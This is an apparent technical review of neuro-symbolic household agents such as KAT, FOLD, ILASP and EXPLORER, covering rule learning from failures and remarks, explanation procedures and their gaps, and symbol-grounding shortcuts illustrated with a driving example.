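### Strict rules from imperfect evidence

KAT's method depends on having a simulator in which failures do no harm. VirtualHome already prevents agents from switching on an open appliance, and KAT turns that hidden behaviour into a written rule. In a real home, the agent would need either an equally accurate simulator or many real attempts. Repeated attempts are acceptable for switching on a microwave but not for dropping glasses.

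The 90% thresholds also allow KAT to learn a strict rule from evidence that contains exceptions. Suppose 95% of the attempts with an open door fail, because most of them involve microwaves and washing machines, while the few with an oven succeed. KAT could still conclude that no appliance works with its door open. The planner would then never try to switch on an open oven, so the agent might not discover the mistake. A default would be safer:

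```
impossible switch_on(A, E) if opened(E), not ab(E)
```

A designer, or the agent itself, could then add ovens as an exception.

### From a remark to a rule

KAT's other method starts with a remark from a person. In an example from Dodampegama and Sridharan, the person points out that another agent can't put a cake in the microwave because the door is shut. KAT sends GPT-4o mini the remark, two worked examples and the forms that axioms can take. The LLM returns a candidate axiom, and KAT discards any output in the wrong format.

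KAT then fits the candidate to its existing vocabulary. If it has no entry for cakes, it queries the LLM for the known categories they belong to and chooses the most specific one. If the remark uses "pick" and the program has an action called "grab", KAT matches the two using WordNet, a database of English words and how their meanings relate, so that the program doesn't end up with two names for one action. Finally, KAT replaces the particular cake and microwave with variables and adds the axiom if it is new.

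These checks cover the axiom's form and vocabulary, but not whether it is true. If someone blames the closed door when the real problem is that the cake is too big, KAT will add a rule about doors. Dodampegama and Sridharan do not describe a step in which a person approves a new axiom.

### How much KAT learned

To test both methods, Dodampegama and Sridharan added a third agent to a team of a human and a fully informed KAT agent. They removed about 40 to 45% of the new agent's knowledge, then ran ten episodes of three runs each. Within each episode, the new agent kept what it had learned from one run to the next. According to their earlier conference paper, the tasks came from only five sequences of four tasks each.

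| Missing knowledge | Found after one run | Found after three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 14 objects | 4–5 | 8–9 |
| 3 actions | 3 | 3 |
| 3 causal laws | 1–2 | 2–3 |
| 10 executability conditions | 6–7 | 9–10 |

Precision was 0.96 for causal laws and 1.0 for executability conditions, so almost everything the agent learned was correct. The reported recall of 1.0 for both is harder to interpret, because it is an average over all 30 runs, and recall measured against all the missing axioms would be at most about 0.7 after the first run.

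Dodampegama and Sridharan say they compared the learned axioms with a complete program, but they don't say which axioms they counted as missing. A recall of 1.0 fits the table only if they counted fewer than all of the missing axioms, perhaps just those that a remark or a simulated failure had brought up in that run. The recall would then mean that the agent learned every rule it had a chance to learn, but not every missing one.

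The remarks were also unusually helpful. A script generated them from the template "Agent A can or cannot execute action X on object Y because Z", taking the reasons from the complete rule programs, so the LLM only had to translate a rule from English back into logic. A person might just say "it's shut" or give no reason. The high precision shows that the LLM can translate a rule when the remark contains it, but not that the agent can learn from ordinary conversation.

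With the learned knowledge, the team needed 24% fewer steps and 16% less time. Most of this gain probably comes from having an extra worker. Without the knowledge, the new agent often could not make a valid plan, so the other two did all the work. In a separate experiment, adding a second fully informed KAT agent to the team similarly reduced the number of steps by 20%.

### Learning a default, then its exceptions

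KAT learns axioms about actions and their effects. Other programs learn defaults with exceptions, using inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples and background knowledge. *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta, 2017) introduced an ILP algorithm called FOLD, which first learns a general rule, then treats the cases that the rule gets wrong as a new learning problem.

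The example for FOLD has two birds that fly, Tweety and Et, and two animals that don't, a penguin called Polly and a cat called Kitty. The background knowledge includes the fact that penguins are birds.

1. It starts with the rule that everything flies, which is right about Tweety and Et and wrong about Polly and Kitty.
2. It considers adding one condition: bird, penguin or cat. "Bird" keeps both flying animals and removes Kitty. The other two conditions would remove both flying animals, so FOLD chooses "bird".
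3. The rule is still wrong about Polly, and no further condition of this kind would remove Polly while keeping Tweety and Et.
4. FOLD swaps the examples, so that Polly becomes a case to explain instead of one to avoid. The condition "penguin" explains it.
5. FOLD makes up a new name for the exception, ab0, and connects it to the first rule.

```
fly(X) if bird(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X) if penguin(X).
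```

Apart from the names, these are the rules a person would write for Tweety. FOIL, the older algorithm that FOLD extends, instead learns that anything flies if it is neither a cat nor a penguin. This fits all four animals but also implies that a fridge can fly. FOLD avoids that mistake by looking for a positive description first and using "not" only for exceptions.

If the examples also include a jet that flies, and nothing else about it is known, FOLD adds a rule for that one jet. Shakerin and colleagues classify such a case as noise, but here the example is true and the background knowledge lacks the fact that a jet is an aircraft. A reviewer who finds a rule about a single object should therefore check for missing background knowledge before deleting the rule.

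Learning exceptions can improve accuracy. On a set of 125 credit decisions, a version of FOLD that also handles numbers was 81% accurate, compared with 53% for ALEPH, a widely used ILP program that leaves exceptions for the user to add by hand. On two other datasets where FOLD found no exceptions, the two programs' accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point.

Exceptions do not always make rules easier to read. Shakerin and colleagues report that FOLD needs four rules to identify poisonous mushrooms, while other ILP systems need nine, but FOLD's four rules depend on another five that define exceptions. These nine rules are shorter, with 12 conditions instead of 18, but they are nested. A mushroom with narrow gills is poisonous unless the gills are crowded, but that exception does not apply if the stalk widens in a certain way. Another exception, for mushrooms with no smell, has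 exceptions of its own. A person can follow these rules, but only someone who knows about mushrooms could tell whether they make sense.

FOLD also guarantees that its rules fit every training example, including any that contain mistakes. A later version, FOLD-R++, removes unnecessary rules and exceptions to reduce this problem, according to *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025).

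### Searching for the cheapest set of rules

ILASP, another ILP system, searches over whole sets of rules instead of building each rule one condition at a time. It can learn defaults, exceptions, constraints and preferences (Law, Russo and Broda, 2020, *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*). The user provides background knowledge, examples, and a list of the predicates that may appear in a rule. ILASP then looks for the set of rules that fits the examples with the lowest total penalty. Longer rules normally have higher penalties. If the examples may contain errors, ILASP can leave some unexplained, but this adds to the total penalty (*A Model-Oriented Approach for Lifting Symmetries in Answer Set Programming*, 2022).

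Suppose ILASP scores a rule by adding 1 for each atom and 1 for each example the rule fails to explain, and looks for the lowest total. The agent has seen many novels in the library and two cookbooks elsewhere. The rule "in(B, library) if book(B)" has two atoms and gets two cases wrong, for a total of 4. Adding the exception "not cookbook(B)" lowers the total to 3. But if both cookbooks are red and none of the novels are, adding "not red(B)" instead also gives 3, and ILASP could return either rule. Seeing one red novel in the library would break the tie in favour of the cookbook exception. The user could also prevent the colour exception by leaving colour off the list of allowed predicates.

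That list is therefore important for a reviewer to check. ILASP cannot learn an exception for cookbooks if "cookbook" is not on it, but a long list makes the search slow. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (2018) reports that ILASP3 could learn from artificial datasets even when a large share of the examples were wrong. However, ILASP3 had to write out every possible rule before it could begin, which limited the problems it could handle. Rader and Russo still list the need to restrict the search heavily as a weakness of systems that combine ASP with neural networks.

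### Learning exceptions while playing

An agent that learns as it acts must use its rules before it has seen many examples. In *EXPLORER*, Basu, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) built such an agent for text games. The agent reads a description of a home and chooses what to do. At first, a neural network explores the game. After each game, the agent learns rules from the actions that earned a reward. In later games, it tries its rules first and uses the network when they give no usable action.

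For instance, the agent may learn that apples go in the fridge, then get no reward for putting a rotten apple there. It adds an exception:

```
insert(X, fridge) if apple(X), not ab(X).
ab(X)             if rotten(X).
```

An exception must cover fewer examples than its default. EXPLORER also uses WordNet to generalise rules, so a rule about apples can become one about fruit and apply to an orange the agent has never encountered.

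In the hardest tidying games with unfamiliar objects, EXPLORER scored up to 0.83 out of 1, compared with 0.63 without generalisation and 0.30 for a neural network alone. But in medium games with unfamiliar objects, the network alone scored 0.73 and EXPLORER at most 0.64. Basu and colleagues think this is because generalising across places, such as a clothes line and a clothes drier, led to wrong actions. With a stronger neural network, EXPLORER outscored that network alone at every level.

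A reader can spot some bad rules in the published list of learned rules, but may miss others that have high confidence scores. Each score, with a maximum of 2, is based on how often the rule earned a reward and how far it generalises. One rule, that any "structure" goes in the fridge, scores only 0.6 and is obviously wrong. Another, that anything used goes in the trash can, scores 1.96, presumably because the used things in those games were rubbish. In a real home, an agent following that rule would throw away used dinner plates. The scores measure how well rules worked in the games, so they don't account for situations the games left out.

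### Checking a rule before the agent uses it

In *ABD*, Batzoglou (2026) measured how often exceptions that fit the available cases fail on new ones. Eleven LLMs received invented worlds of 9 to 12 objects and default rules that some objects broke. Each LLM had to write one definition of "abnormal" that made the defaults consistent with every world it had seen. Calling every object abnormal would always meet this requirement, so Batzoglou also counted how many more exceptions each definition made than necessary.

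On new worlds, the number of unnecessary exceptions roughly doubled. In a harder version, where some facts were unknown and the definition had to work whatever they turned out to be, definitions that had worked on the original worlds often failed outright on new ones. GPT-5.4 came closest to the minimum number of exceptions on the original worlds, but its definitions were very long and often failed on new worlds. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer has good reason to distrust a long exception that fits every known case.

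A reviewer should therefore see the evidence as well as the rule: the remark or trials the rule came from, how many cases it covers, and how well it does on cases the agent did not learn from. Mota and Sridharan's robot already tests candidate axioms on unseen examples. Requiring a person's approval would also be practical at KAT's scale, because the agent in the experiment gained seven to nine axioms in its first run, which someone could read in a few minutes. Until the axioms are approved, the agent could keep them in a separate file and plan without them. This would be slower, but a new rule can change conclusions on other subjects, so it needs the same before-and-after comparison as a designer's edit.

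Rules will accumulate over months of use. Mota and Sridharan's robot merges overlapping axioms and gives each one a strength that fades unless the robot uses or relearns it. The robot deletes axioms whose strength falls too low. This keeps the program short, but how often an agent uses a rule is a poor guide to its importance. A rule against moving a pan of burning oil might go unused for years, but the agent would still need it if a pan caught fire.

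## How explanations are built from the rules

KAT answers questions about its decisions by searching the rules it plans with, including any it has learned. Dodampegama and Sridharan based its answers on explainable agency, a set of abilities that the AI researcher Pat Langley and his colleagues proposed for agents that have to account for what they do. In Dodampegama and Sridharan's summary, an agent should be able to:

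- justify a decision on request, by considering the alternatives;
- report what it did, at a suitable level of detail;
- describe how events departed from its plan and how it adapted;
- put all this in terms that people use, such as beliefs and goals.

### Four kinds of question

People can ask KAT why it took an action, why it did not take another, why it believed something, and what would happen if it or the human did something else. For each kind of question, a procedure collects literals from the program and its answer set. A literal is an atom, such as opened(fridge), or its strong negation. KAT then puts these literals into sentence templates.

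To explain an action, KAT looks at what the action made possible. Suppose it found a slice of bread and then picked it up. (Finding an object means moving and turning until the agent has located it.) The program contains this executability condition:

```
impossible grab(A, O) if -found(A, O)
```

1. KAT takes the actions that came after the one in question, such as picking up the bread.
2. It looks up the executability conditions that could have prevented them.
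3. It keeps the conditions that were true before the action in question. In this case, it had not found the bread.
4. It reports the literals in those conditions that changed by the next step.

KAT answers that it had not found the bread yet and planned to grab it in the next step. If the action was the last in the plan, KAT gives the goal as its reason.

The published procedure checks whether a fluent changed, but not who changed it. Suppose the human opens the fridge while KAT is walking over to get the milk. If someone then asked KAT why it walked to the fridge, it would correctly answer that it had not been at the fridge, but it would also say that the fridge had been closed, which has nothing to do with why it walked.

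To explain why it did not take an action, KAT looks for an executability condition that ruled the action out at that step. In one run, the human picked up the bread first, and KAT explained that it had not grabbed the bread because the human was holding it. If no such condition applies, KAT checks whether something the action needed to take effect was missing.

*Explainable Reasoning and Learning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, by Dodampegama and Sridharan, adds a last resort for explaining why KAT did not choose an action. KAT compares the cost of its plan with the cost of the same plan plus that action, and gives the higher cost as its reason. But if every action costs something, adding one always raises the plan's cost, even if the action could have replaced two others. A fairer test would have the solver find the cheapest plan that includes the action, and KAT plans quickly enough for this to be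 practical.

To explain a belief, KAT finds a rule with that belief as its head and a true body, and reports the body. Belief tracing repeats this for each literal in the body until no more rules apply. Mota and Sridharan developed it for their block-stacking robot. In one example, someone asks the robot why it did not pick up a white block. In simplified form, the trace is:

```
the robot did not pick up the white block, because
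   the white block was below the green can, because
      the green can was on the white block (observed at step 0)
```

A trace can contain only the rules the agent has. To explain why it believed the white block was now on the green can, the robot needed a causal law about what happens when it puts one object on another. Once it had learned that law, it could answer that it had put the block there itself.

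For a "what if" question, KAT starts from the latest known state and simulates one step at a time. It uses the trees to predict the human's actions and its usual planning to choose its own. At the step in question, it substitutes the hypothetical action, then simulates one more step. For example, when asked what would happen if the human grabbed the cutlets in step 2, KAT answers that the cutlets would be in the human's hands in step 3. This is correct but not very useful, because the person probably wants to know whether KAT would act differently as a result. KAT would have to continue the simulation to answer that.

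### Why KAT left the water glass alone

In Dodampegama and Sridharan's main example, KAT and the human are in the kitchen making breakfast, and a water glass is in the bedroom. Someone asks KAT why it did not find the glass in step 1. The relevant axiom prevents KAT from looking for something that another agent, T, has already found:

```
impossible find(A, O) if agent_found(T, O)
```

The published axiom has a minus sign before agent_found, which would stop KAT from looking for things that nobody else had found. Dodampegama and Sridharan's description of the example only makes sense without the minus sign, so the sign is probably a misprint.

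KAT's trees have predicted that the human will find the glass, which leads to these three literals:

```
occurs(exo_find(human, waterglass), 0)
holds(agent_found(human, waterglass), 1)
-occurs(find(agent, waterglass), 1)
```

The top line is the prediction, and the middle line is its effect. That effect makes the body of the axiom true, so the bottom line follows and KAT cannot look for the glass at step 1. KAT answers, "I predicted that the human will find the water glass". The answer describes the rules accurately and makes clear that the reason is a prediction, whereas in the bread example the reason was something KAT had observed.

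The answer does not show that KAT would have gone for the glass without the prediction. KAT's first action was to find the bread, which was in the same room, and it might have done that anyway. A reviewer could check by removing the prediction and running the solver again. If the new plan also starts with the bread, the prediction made no difference to that step.

The questioner then asks why KAT predicts that the human will grab the glass in step 2. KAT answers that "the human wants to bring the glass to the table". The rules cannot explain this prediction, so KAT searches the trees and returns the predicted action and the branches that led to it.

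Those branches cannot include what the human wants, because the trees' inputs are facts such as what the human has just done and is holding. A branch could support an answer such as "the human has just found the glass and has a free hand", but not one about where the human wants to take the glass.

Dodampegama and Sridharan's *Reasoning and Explanation Generation in Ad hoc Collaboration between Humans and Embodied AI* reports the same answer from a 2024 version of the agent, whose trees had no information about the task. Those trees used the human's recent actions and objects, position and orientation, distance from the kitchen table and counter, and the number of objects on the table. The motive must have come from somewhere else, perhaps the shared goal in the rule program or the wording of a template. The answer is therefore weak evidence that the agent inferred the motive from the task's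 objects, even though it is reasonable to infer that the human wants to put a glass on the table if breakfast requires one there.

The question was why KAT predicted that the human would grab the glass, and the motive doesn't explain that. The motive may still be true, because the simulated human is a program that plans towards the same goal as KAT. But if the prediction turns out to be wrong, a reviewer needs to see the branch that produced it, and a plausible motive could lead them to look in the wrong place. Langley's requirements may encourage this kind of answer, since "the human wants to" sounds more like a human explanation than a list of branches does.

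The branches are only part of the reason for a prediction. If the trees for the glass and the cutlets both predict a grab, the tree that combines their outputs selects which prediction KAT uses, but the published procedure does not report how that selection was made. A reviewer would also need a tree's training examples to find out why it tests a particular condition.

### What the explanation scores measure

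Dodampegama and Sridharan tested the four procedures with 32 questions about steps in 10 household scenarios.

| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you do this? | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Why did you not do that? | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Why did you believe this? | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| What would happen if? | 1.00 | 0.78 |

In *Explainable Agency in Ad hoc Collaboration between Humans and Embodied AI*, Dodampegama and Sridharan calculate precision and recall by comparing the literals in KAT's answers with the expected ones. KAT's answers to "what if" questions, for example, included no irrelevant literals but left out more than a fifth of the expected ones.

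The experimenters used the agent's own saved answer sets to determine which literals were correct. A high score therefore means KAT found the right entries in its own records. If the trees wrongly predicted that the human would fetch the glass, an answer citing that prediction would still count as correct. The scores also cover only the literals, not the finished sentences, so they might not drop if the wording added an unsupported motive.

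No human judges took part, so the test does not show whether the answers are clear or useful. Explanations can be accurate without helping. Fernandes and Sardinha found no statistically significant improvement in performance when they gave people explanations from an AI teammate.

The test was also small, with only about eight questions of each type if the experimenters asked each question once. All eight scores are identical to those for the 2024 version, so they probably come from the same test. That version did not use an LLM to anticipate tasks, so the scores may not measure how well KAT explains an action it takes to prepare for the next task.

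Mota and Sridharan ran a larger test, with 400 questions about real scenes and 400 about simulated ones. They worked out the expected answers partly by hand. On real scenes, the robot's recall rose when it had learned the axioms missing from its program, from 65% to 94% for questions about why it took an action and from 69% to 100% for questions about why it did not take one.

The test measures whether the robot gives the right reasons, which depends on both its knowledge and how well it reports its reasoning. A robot that lacks an axiom cannot have used it in a plan, so an accurate account of its decision would omit that axiom and score lower. The lower scores therefore do not mean that the robot misreported its reasoning.

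### Explaining what is absent

The household program assumes by default that a book is in the library when it has no evidence that the book is abnormal, as a cookbook would be, or that it is somewhere else.

Tools differ in how they explain such "not" conditions. xclingo builds justifications by tracing the rules that produced each atom. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, point out that it does not explain default negation. For a book n, a trace of this kind would be:

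```
n is in the library, because
   n is a book
```

A strict rule that all books are in the library would give the same trace, so a reader cannot tell that the agent used a default. If book n turns out to be a cookbook that nobody had recorded as one, the trace does not show that the agent had assumed it was not a cookbook.

s(CASP), which reasons backwards from a question, can explain absences. Tudor and colleagues describe its justification as the trace of a successful derivation. If the derivation fails, s(CASP) gives a trace for the negated question instead. It can treat a "not" condition inside a rule the same way, so the simplified justification becomes:

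```
n is in the library, because
   n is a book, and
   nothing shows that n is abnormal, because
      nothing shows that n is a cookbook, and
   nothing shows that n is not in the library, because
      nothing shows that n is in another room
```

A reviewer who finds the book in the kitchen can now see which assumption to check. The same is true of beliefs about objects the agent has not seen for a while. Under the inertia rules, the agent continues to believe the milk is in the fridge as long as nothing shows that it has moved. A trace that left out absences would give only the last time the agent saw the milk, and a reader could easily miss that the agent had assumed nobody had taken it since.

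KAT's belief procedure collects the fluents that support a belief, then looks for rules that support those fluents. Dodampegama and Sridharan do not describe a step for explaining why something could not be derived, so KAT may lack such explanations, as xclingo does.

Saribatur and colleagues avoid the gap by using strong negation. One of their programs decides whether a cactus grows slowly, and one of its conditions is that the cactus does not have a leaf-like shape. They added rules that derive this from the shape it does have, such as flattened and padded, so xclingo can give that shape as the reason. This works because there are only a few possible shapes. It would not work for the library default, because the designer would have to write rules proving that each book is not an exception.

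Explaining every absence makes the traces long. To show that nothing places n in another room, a full justification has to cover each room and every rule that could put n there, so in a large house most of the explanation would be about places where the book is not.

### Shorter explanations

Saribatur and colleagues shorten explanations by simplifying the program for a chosen set of cases. They remove details that make no difference in those cases and merge details that have the same effect. In their notation, P is the program, F the facts of one case, AS the answer sets and m the simplification. Every case in the set must satisfy this condition:

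m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F))

In other words, solving the original program and then simplifying the result must give the same answer as solving the simplified program.

In one example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. A flower needs water if it grows in water or mud. All three flowers in the set have spiky leaves, so the simplified program drops that condition. It also merges water and mud into one habitat, "water or mud".

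The simplified program gives the right answer for all three flowers. But if a fourth flower has smooth leaves, grows in mud and has a large head, the simplified program predicts a scent and the original does not. An explanation that is accurate for past cases can therefore mislead someone trying to predict a new one. If the household agent's camera worked in every saved situation, a simplified explanation could leave out this condition, and the reader would not expect the agent to behave differently when the camera breaks. People did answer questions faster with shorter explanations in Saribatur and colleagues' experiment, so a sensible compromise is to show the short version first and keep the full one available.

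### A faithful trace can still be incomplete

A justification is faithful if the agent used every rule and fact in it. A program can easily check this for the symbolic steps by comparing each one with the answer set. A full account of the decision must also explain where the facts and goals came from, and why the solver chose this plan over others. The table lists places where a trace from KAT or a similar agent can stop, and what a reviewer needs to continue.

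| Where the trace stops | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| An observation | The camera image and the output of the recognition model |
| A prediction about the human | The branches of the trees and the examples they learned from |
| An anticipated task | The LLM's prompt and answer, and the validator's changes |
| A choice between workable plans | The cost function and the cost of the alternatives |
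| An object missing from the program | A record of what the agent left out before planning |

A trace can faithfully report the literals an agent used even when those literals are wrong. Mota and Sridharan's robot turns high-probability observations into literals it treats as certain, and its recognition of spatial relations had an error rate of about 15%. "I observed the green can on the white block" may therefore accurately report what is in the program even if the can was beside the block.

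Explanations of anticipated tasks have a similar gap. When KAT picked up wine for the guests on its way to get a board game, it was preparing for a task that nobody had assigned yet. KAT could give that task as its goal, but none of the four procedures explains why the LLM suggested the task or why the validator kept it.

In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues accept such gaps in the design of their hybrid agents, called LEIAs (Language-Endowed Intelligent Agents). A knowledge-based layer interprets requests and makes decisions, while a lower layer uses learned models to recognise objects and control movement. On-screen "under-the-hood panels" show the agents' interpretations, reasoning and current agenda while they work.

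In a simulated demonstration, a man called Danny asks a ground robot and a drone to find his lost keys. The ground robot's panels show that its search plan has three preconditions: it must have the object's type, its appearance, and the place where someone last saw it. It has only the first, so it asks Danny for the other two. It then agrees on a plan with the drone, and they search the apartment zone by zone. When the ground robot finds the keys, it reports their position to the drone using compass directions and to Danny in relation to the furniture, because people usually find that easier.

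The panels explain why the robot asked its questions and why it stopped searching, but they do not cover the learned parts, including how the robots move and search a zone. Nirenburg and colleagues argue that agents mainly need to explain what users want explained, and that machine learning suits the parts that need no explanation. This is reasonable while everything works, but users may need other parts explained when something goes wrong. If the robots search the right zone and miss the keys, Danny would want to know whether they didn't look behind the couch or looked there and didn't recognise the keys. The panels could show what the robot thought it saw, but not why it interpreted the scene that way.

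### Neural networks and LLMs in the explanation

If a neural network replaced KAT's trees, the symbolic part of the trace would still show that KAT left the glass because it predicted that the human would find it. But the reviewer could no longer follow a few yes-or-no questions to see where that prediction came from. They could change one input at a time, such as the human's position, and see whether the prediction changed. This can show which inputs mattered in a particular case, but not the steps by which the network reached its prediction. Another program could generate a reason afterwards, but Nirenburg and colleagues warn that such reasons may not be the real ones.

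An LLM that rewords the trace, as in the restaurant bot, can misstate it even when the reasoning is correct. For example, it might turn "nothing shows that n is a cookbook" into "n is not a cookbook". The second version sounds more natural, but it changes default negation into strong negation, so a reader would think the agent had checked this rather than assumed it.

An LLM could also add a reason that is not in the trace. Templates do not fully prevent this, since KAT uses them and still gave an unsupported motive for the human. But a person can check a template once because its wording stays the same, whereas an LLM may word the same trace differently each time, so someone would have to check every answer against the trace.

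Asking an LLM to explain its own decision is even less reliable, because it has no trace to reword. Tudor and colleagues note that it may justify a different solution from the one it gave, or make up a justification. With a hybrid agent, a reviewer can at least compare the LLM's explanation with the solver's trace, if the agent saves both.

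## Whether the symbols mean what their names say

If a household agent gives "the cup is on the table" as a reason, a reader pictures a cup. The solver has only the atom on(cup, table), and it would use that atom the same way if the camera's recognition model labeled every bowl a cup. The explanation helps the reader only if the agent applies each symbol to the things its name describes. KAT's experiments did not test this because the simulator supplied every object's location. In a real home, learned models would have to supply many of those facts.

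### Names that the solver ignores

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that readable names make this problem easy to miss. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), he considers a small causal diagram. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of them can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks much easier to understand than a neural network, but Wentworth thinks the words are doing most of the work. His argument has three steps:

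1. The mathematics ignores labels. If someone replaces "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings, every calculation comes out the same. The same diagram could describe how room temperature and exercise affect a person's sleep.
2. Interpreting a system means finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world. For a neural network, a success would be finding a neuron that responds reliably to trees.
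3. A label is no evidence of such a correspondence. To find out whether a node named "tree" really tracks trees, someone has to test it just as they would test a neuron, so the node is no easier to verify.

He adds that neural networks could even have an advantage here, because nobody is tempted to think they know what unnamed parts mean.

The first step certainly holds for answer set programs. Here are the household agent's library default and its exception for cookbooks, with random names:

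```
g1(B, g2) if g3(B), not g4(B), not -g1(B, g2).
g4(B)     if g5(B).
```

A solver computes the same answer sets as before, except for the names. But a reader who had never seen the original could not tell that the rules are about books. With other names, the same rules would mean that patients with an infection get penicillin unless they are allergic to it.

Renaming a program's symbols is an old way to test whether they mean what their names say. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. According to *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a blog post named after his phrase for this habit, he advised a researcher with a main loop called UNDERSTAND to rename it G0034 and see whether anyone still found it convincing. The essay *Truly Part of You* repeats his example of a program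 that represents happiness as a state of mind. Once "state of mind" is renamed G1073, the program contains only the information that happiness is a G1073, and the programmer can "see if he still admires his system".

McDermott criticized programs whose names implied abilities that the code did not have. Wentworth's narrower concern, which applies even to code that works well, is that a name can imply a link to the world that nobody has checked.

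### What a reader can still see

A reader can still follow the logic of the renamed program. They can see that g4 blocks the first rule and that only g5 produces g4, so they can work out that adding g5 for some object will withdraw a conclusion about it. Even without meaningful names, a reader can trace conclusions and predict the effects of edits within the program, but they can't tell when g5 will be true in an actual home.

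Several readers of Wentworth's post objected that this kind of structure matters. In a rule program where no atom depends on itself through a "not", a reviewer can trace a conclusion back through the rules and ignore everything else. A large network trained end to end has no such divisions, so any input might affect any output.

Another objection is that people build some symbols by hand. An agent can get the season from a calendar and the state of the fridge from a door sensor, and a person can check both connections. Hand-built connections can also go wrong, for example if a designer lets the doorbell set "guests are here" and a courier rings it. But a reviewer can foresee that mistake by reading the code.

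The same goes for a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. It is not interpretable as a tree detector by Wentworth's definition, because it does not track trees reliably. A reviewer can still predict that it will fail in autumn, and can rename it "green area" if the name is misleading. With a learned detector, the reviewer may not know what to rename it.

A comment published with Wentworth's post accepts the main point but finds the title too strong, because size also affects how easy a system is to interpret. A system with 5 unlabelled parts is obviously easier to interpret than a deep learning system that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is readable. The commenter suggests the more defensible claim that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

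A hybrid agent can be at both ends of this scale at once, with a short list of rules and a recognition network that has millions of adjustable numbers. Wentworth compares a named node with a neuron that somebody has already picked out. In a large network, someone first has to find the right neuron or group of neurons, but in a hybrid the rules show which output should mean "tree", so a reviewer can start testing it with pictures straight away. Whether the output passes the test depends on how the network could have learned the symbol.

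### Right answers from wrong symbols

When a network learns from pictures that people have labeled as cups, its "cup" output is tied directly to what people call a cup. But one attraction of hybrids such as NeurASP is that a network can learn through the rules, from final answers alone. The network may then match symbols to the wrong things and still produce right answers, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

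Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the problem with a driving system. A network looks at a dashcam picture and reports whether there is a pedestrian and whether there is a red light. Rules then choose the action:

```
stop if pedestrian.
stop if red_light.
go   if not stop.
```

The training pictures are labeled with the correct action but not with pedestrians or lights. There are four possible situations and four possible reports for each, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 ways to map situations to reports. The table shows which reports lead to the correct action.

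| True situation | Correct action | Reports that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian or both |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian or both |
| Pedestrian and red light | Stop | Red light, pedestrian or both |

So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings give the correct action every time, but only one is right. More pictures would not help, because all 27 give the same action for every picture. A better solver would not help either, because the rules are correct and the solver applies them correctly.

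The number of mappings that fit the training data perfectly grows quickly. In Marconato and colleagues' analysis, each group of M combinations of symbols that lead to the same answer multiplies that number by M to the power of M. If the network also outputs a symbol for green lights, which these rules do not use, two combinations lead to "go" and six to "stop", so 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624 mappings fit.

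These counts assume that a network can learn any mapping, and they do not measure how likely it is to learn a wrong one. The right mapping might be easier to learn than most of the others, but the training score does not favor it.

Wrong mappings also produce wrong explanations. Under 24 of the 27, the explanation sometimes includes something that is not there, such as a red light on a street with no traffic lights. Under another two, this never happens, but the explanation omits one of the reasons when a pedestrian and a red light are both present. The trace is faithful in all these cases because the solver used the atom red_light.

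### An exception that the tests did not cover

Now suppose a designer adapts the rules for an ambulance. In an emergency it may pass a red light, but it must still stop for pedestrians. The designer changes one line:

```
stop if pedestrian.
stop if red_light, not emergency.
go   if not stop.
```

The edit is correct. This example assumes that the driver turns on a switch in an emergency, so the system is never wrong about whether there is one. The 27 mappings, which were equally good before, now behave differently.

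| Behaviour in an emergency | Mappings |
|---|---|
| Correct in every situation | 4 |
| Sometimes stops needlessly at a red light, but always stops for pedestrians | 8 |
| Sometimes drives on when there is a pedestrian | 15 |

The 15 dangerous mappings are those that report only a red light in at least one of the two situations with a pedestrian. Of the 4 that act correctly, only one reports every situation correctly. The other three get some red lights wrong without affecting these actions.

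A system can therefore pass every test, then become dangerous after a correct edit to a rule that anyone can read. Formal theories of belief revision do not help, because they start with sentences whose meanings are already given. An auditor who ran the old and new programs on saved sets of facts would probably miss the problem too. If the network had recorded a pedestrian as a red light, the auditor would see an ambulance passing a red light in an emergency, as intended. The auditor has to start from the pictures, not the saved facts, to catch the mistake.

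A mathematical proof can also miss a mismatch between a symbol's name and its meaning. One can easily prove that the new program always stops when the atom "pedestrian" is true, but the proof holds for all 27 mappings, including those under which the program drives at people. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that a guarantee about a hybrid covers what the user wanted only if the formal requirement captures it and the system's symbols keep their intended meaning.

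The network was misclassifying pedestrians before the edit, and the explanations were already wrong. Someone who compared a few dozen explanations with the pictures might have noticed that some cited red lights that were not there. This is a good reason to check explanations against the world even when every decision is correct.

### Shortcuts in trained systems

Marconato and colleagues report that hybrids can reach high accuracy on BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam pictures paired with correct driving decisions, while confusing pedestrians with red lights. The networks also tend to be very confident about the symbols they get wrong. Researchers have found shortcuts in many other test tasks, but nobody has a good estimate of how common they are in real applications.

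A shortcut may not harm a system's decisions if the system only does the task it was trained on. Marconato and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated world that has to reach a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door, while avoiding lava. The agent can reach the pickaxe and the gem in either order, so it can swap the symbols "pickaxe" and "gem" and still earn the full reward. The swap matters only when the agent gets a new task that involves just one of the two objects.

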